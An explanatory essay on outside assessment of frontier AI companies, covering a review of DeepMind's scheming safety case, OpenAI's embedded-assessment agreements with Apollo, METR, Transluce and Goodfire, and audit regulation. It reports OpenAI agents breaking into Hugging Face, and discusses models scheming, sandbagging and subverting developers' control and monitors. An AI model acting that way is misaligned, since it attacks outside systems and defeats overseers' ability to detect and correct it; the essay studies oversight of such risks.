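Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and Daniel Kokotajlo, by then a well-known critic of the company, to review the method of a safety test. The company had retrained a model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations about the testing. The company acted on 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent and 2 of the other 10. A sensible company short of time would prioritize the urgent recommendations, but the same pattern would appear if those were easier to carry out. Outsiders can't make even this rough check for most other reviews.

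### The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

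*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They worked from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

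The reviewers disputed the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused severe harm without hiding anything, because the ordinary checks failed.

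The CrowdStrike example is strong because a model that did the same thing on purpose could pass it off as a mistake, at least once. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the stealth tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging or specified who would use the model internally. The reviewers pointed out that Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.

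Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it only as research. They praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and report no changes it made in response to their review. Publishing the safety case let six people working part-time, with almost no inside access, find serious gaps, but their findings may not have affected any decision.

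They also suggest that reviewers estimate the risks themselves before reading the developer's estimate, so that it doesn't influence theirs. This advice bears on Prendergast's yes-men. It takes time to follow, and the same six people working full time would have needed about two and a half weeks for a single round of criticism, not counting time for the company to answer.

### Six days inside OpenAI

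After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the number of days is easy to check and OpenAI would have noticed a mistake.

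METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 3,900 a day, which would take nearly eleven hours at ten seconds each. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these analysis agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

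The investigators still established a good deal, including that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But even with access to everything at OpenAI, an assessor would have had too much to read and would have had to trust an AI system to choose what mattered.

### The November 2026 agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a pilot phase, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

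| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Free to set priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring still depends on an agreed scope |
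| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it would look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, including to the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how any redaction limits its conclusions.

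Transluce's conditions are in some ways stricter. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, says that it is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can examine at least one. This is a serious gap for the public, because outsiders depend most on the company's own reviewers when models are deployed internally. The gap is smaller for the board, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take a dispute about access directly to the committee.

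That may be the most valuable part of the agreement for the approval problem. The committee otherwise relies largely on the leadership for its information, but here it will get an account that the leadership could not edit. OpenAI still decides which extra material Transluce may see.

### What assessors may do with what employees tell them

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

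The rule has decent reasons behind it, since employees can be wrong about work they only heard about from colleagues, and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every rumour. But it makes soft information hard to use, and that is what an outsider most needs an employee for. In the invented case, if an evaluator had told Apollo about the crashed runs, Apollo could have looked them up in a log. It couldn't have checked a suspicion that another week would have changed the conclusion, and a company would rarely confirm one.

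OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR reported that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI would therefore find out about an employee who wanted to raise something quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. After the dismissals in October, some employees would probably avoid the assessors even if that process worked well.

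### The dispute over employee-level access

OpenAI has given assessors unusual access to checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, but less access than an employee has. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI says in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR listed what an assessor would ideally need, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

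OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company has good reason to start small when it lets outsiders handle its most valuable secrets. However, Altman promised employee-level access, not a gradual approach to it. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

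The disagreement sharpened in early December, about two weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while talks continued.

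The two men may be describing different stages. Apollo agreed to test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control;
- strong tests do not draw out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

A training run can provide a lot of evidence about whether training rewarded subversion, but very little about what models did later, when employees used them for real work. If OpenAI widens the access for the later claims, Chen's description of the access as a beginning will have been fair. If it doesn't, Apollo may have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, as the research group Nightingale predicts. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell which outcome is more likely.

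None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, and giving the assessors employee-level access would not change that. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but its pledge is harder to judge. Critics can read OpenAI's terms and argue about them, whereas it is unclear which organisations have started work at Anthropic, for how long, and with what rights to publish.

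### Compulsory audits and the White House accord

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to get annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The final law instead requires these companies to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, so a company that involved them very little can comply by saying so. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

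Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice must have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is realistic because few such evaluators exist, but it weakens a company's reason to help create more of them. For internal assurance, the Code suggests a role such as head of internal audit, which is very close to Schuett's proposal.

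President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its main effect may be that companies will find it embarrassing to break. Koch (2026), drawing on experience inside an AI company and with whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of this approach.

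OpenAI has linked its November agreements to the accord. ITPro quotes the company as saying that under the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". An outside review of one training run could satisfy that wording, but it would not fulfil Altman's earlier promise, which OpenAI did not mention in the announcement.

A legal duty to hire auditors would prevent a company from ending its audits after an unfavourable one, but it would not make the audits accurate. The polluting plants in Gujarat also had to hire auditors by law, and under the usual system the auditors reported what suited the plants. Auditing an AI company is harder still when the auditor has to judge it against its own rules. An auditor can establish whether OpenAI's advisory group received a Safeguards Report, but would struggle to call a poor judgement by the leadership a breach of those rules.

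### Assessors who want to be invited back

The main objection to all these outside reviews is that the assessors need the company's permission to do the work, and will need it again next year. If an assessor embarrasses the company, it may choose a more lenient one next time. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI approves individual members of some of the teams and has set different terms for each organisation.

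Payment is the easiest part of the problem to fix. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though it accepts computing, equipment and a place to work. OpenAI's 2025 rules for outside testers allowed payment but did not tie it to the results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures. OpenAI's November protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter because assessors may hope for a job at OpenAI. An assessor can also be a takeover target. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

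Unpaid assessors still want access. Transluce's six-week pilot should end in mid-January, and it hopes to begin the larger assessment soon afterwards, but it and OpenAI had not settled the terms when they announced the pilot. Transluce may therefore be asking OpenAI for better access while finishing a critical report on the company. Its staff may well resist the temptation to soften the report, but the auditors studied by Moore and colleagues leaned towards an imaginary client who could offer them nothing.

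Transluce's best protection is its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This serves the same purpose as the record of tests needed in Dye's model, because readers no longer have to guess whether missing evidence exists. OpenAI may have innocent reasons for declining, such as security, so a refusal doesn't prove that it is hiding bad news. But five refusals on the same subject would give readers some reason to suspect it, and OpenAI knows this.

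Apollo's behaviour in December is some evidence against the objection. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI near the start of a pilot it needed OpenAI's cooperation to finish. An organisation whose reputation rests on catching deceptive models also has a lot to lose by approving one, and other companies might stop valuing its approval. On the other hand, Chen's public disappointment showed other assessors that complaining has negative consequences.

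Some proposals would make outside assessors less dependent on the developer. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing organisation called AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), its framework sets out four levels of assurance to distinguish a short review with limited access from a deep one. Other groups have developed ways to test a model without showing its developer the questions, so the company can't prepare for them. Neither the framework nor these tests change who picks the assessor.

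A government or an industry fund could do that by paying assessors from a common pool and assigning them at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. For now, there are few assessors to choose from. METR alone has reviewed Anthropic's reports, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and begun work on OpenAI's largest training run, so random assignment would often pick a group that already had a relationship with the company it was checking.
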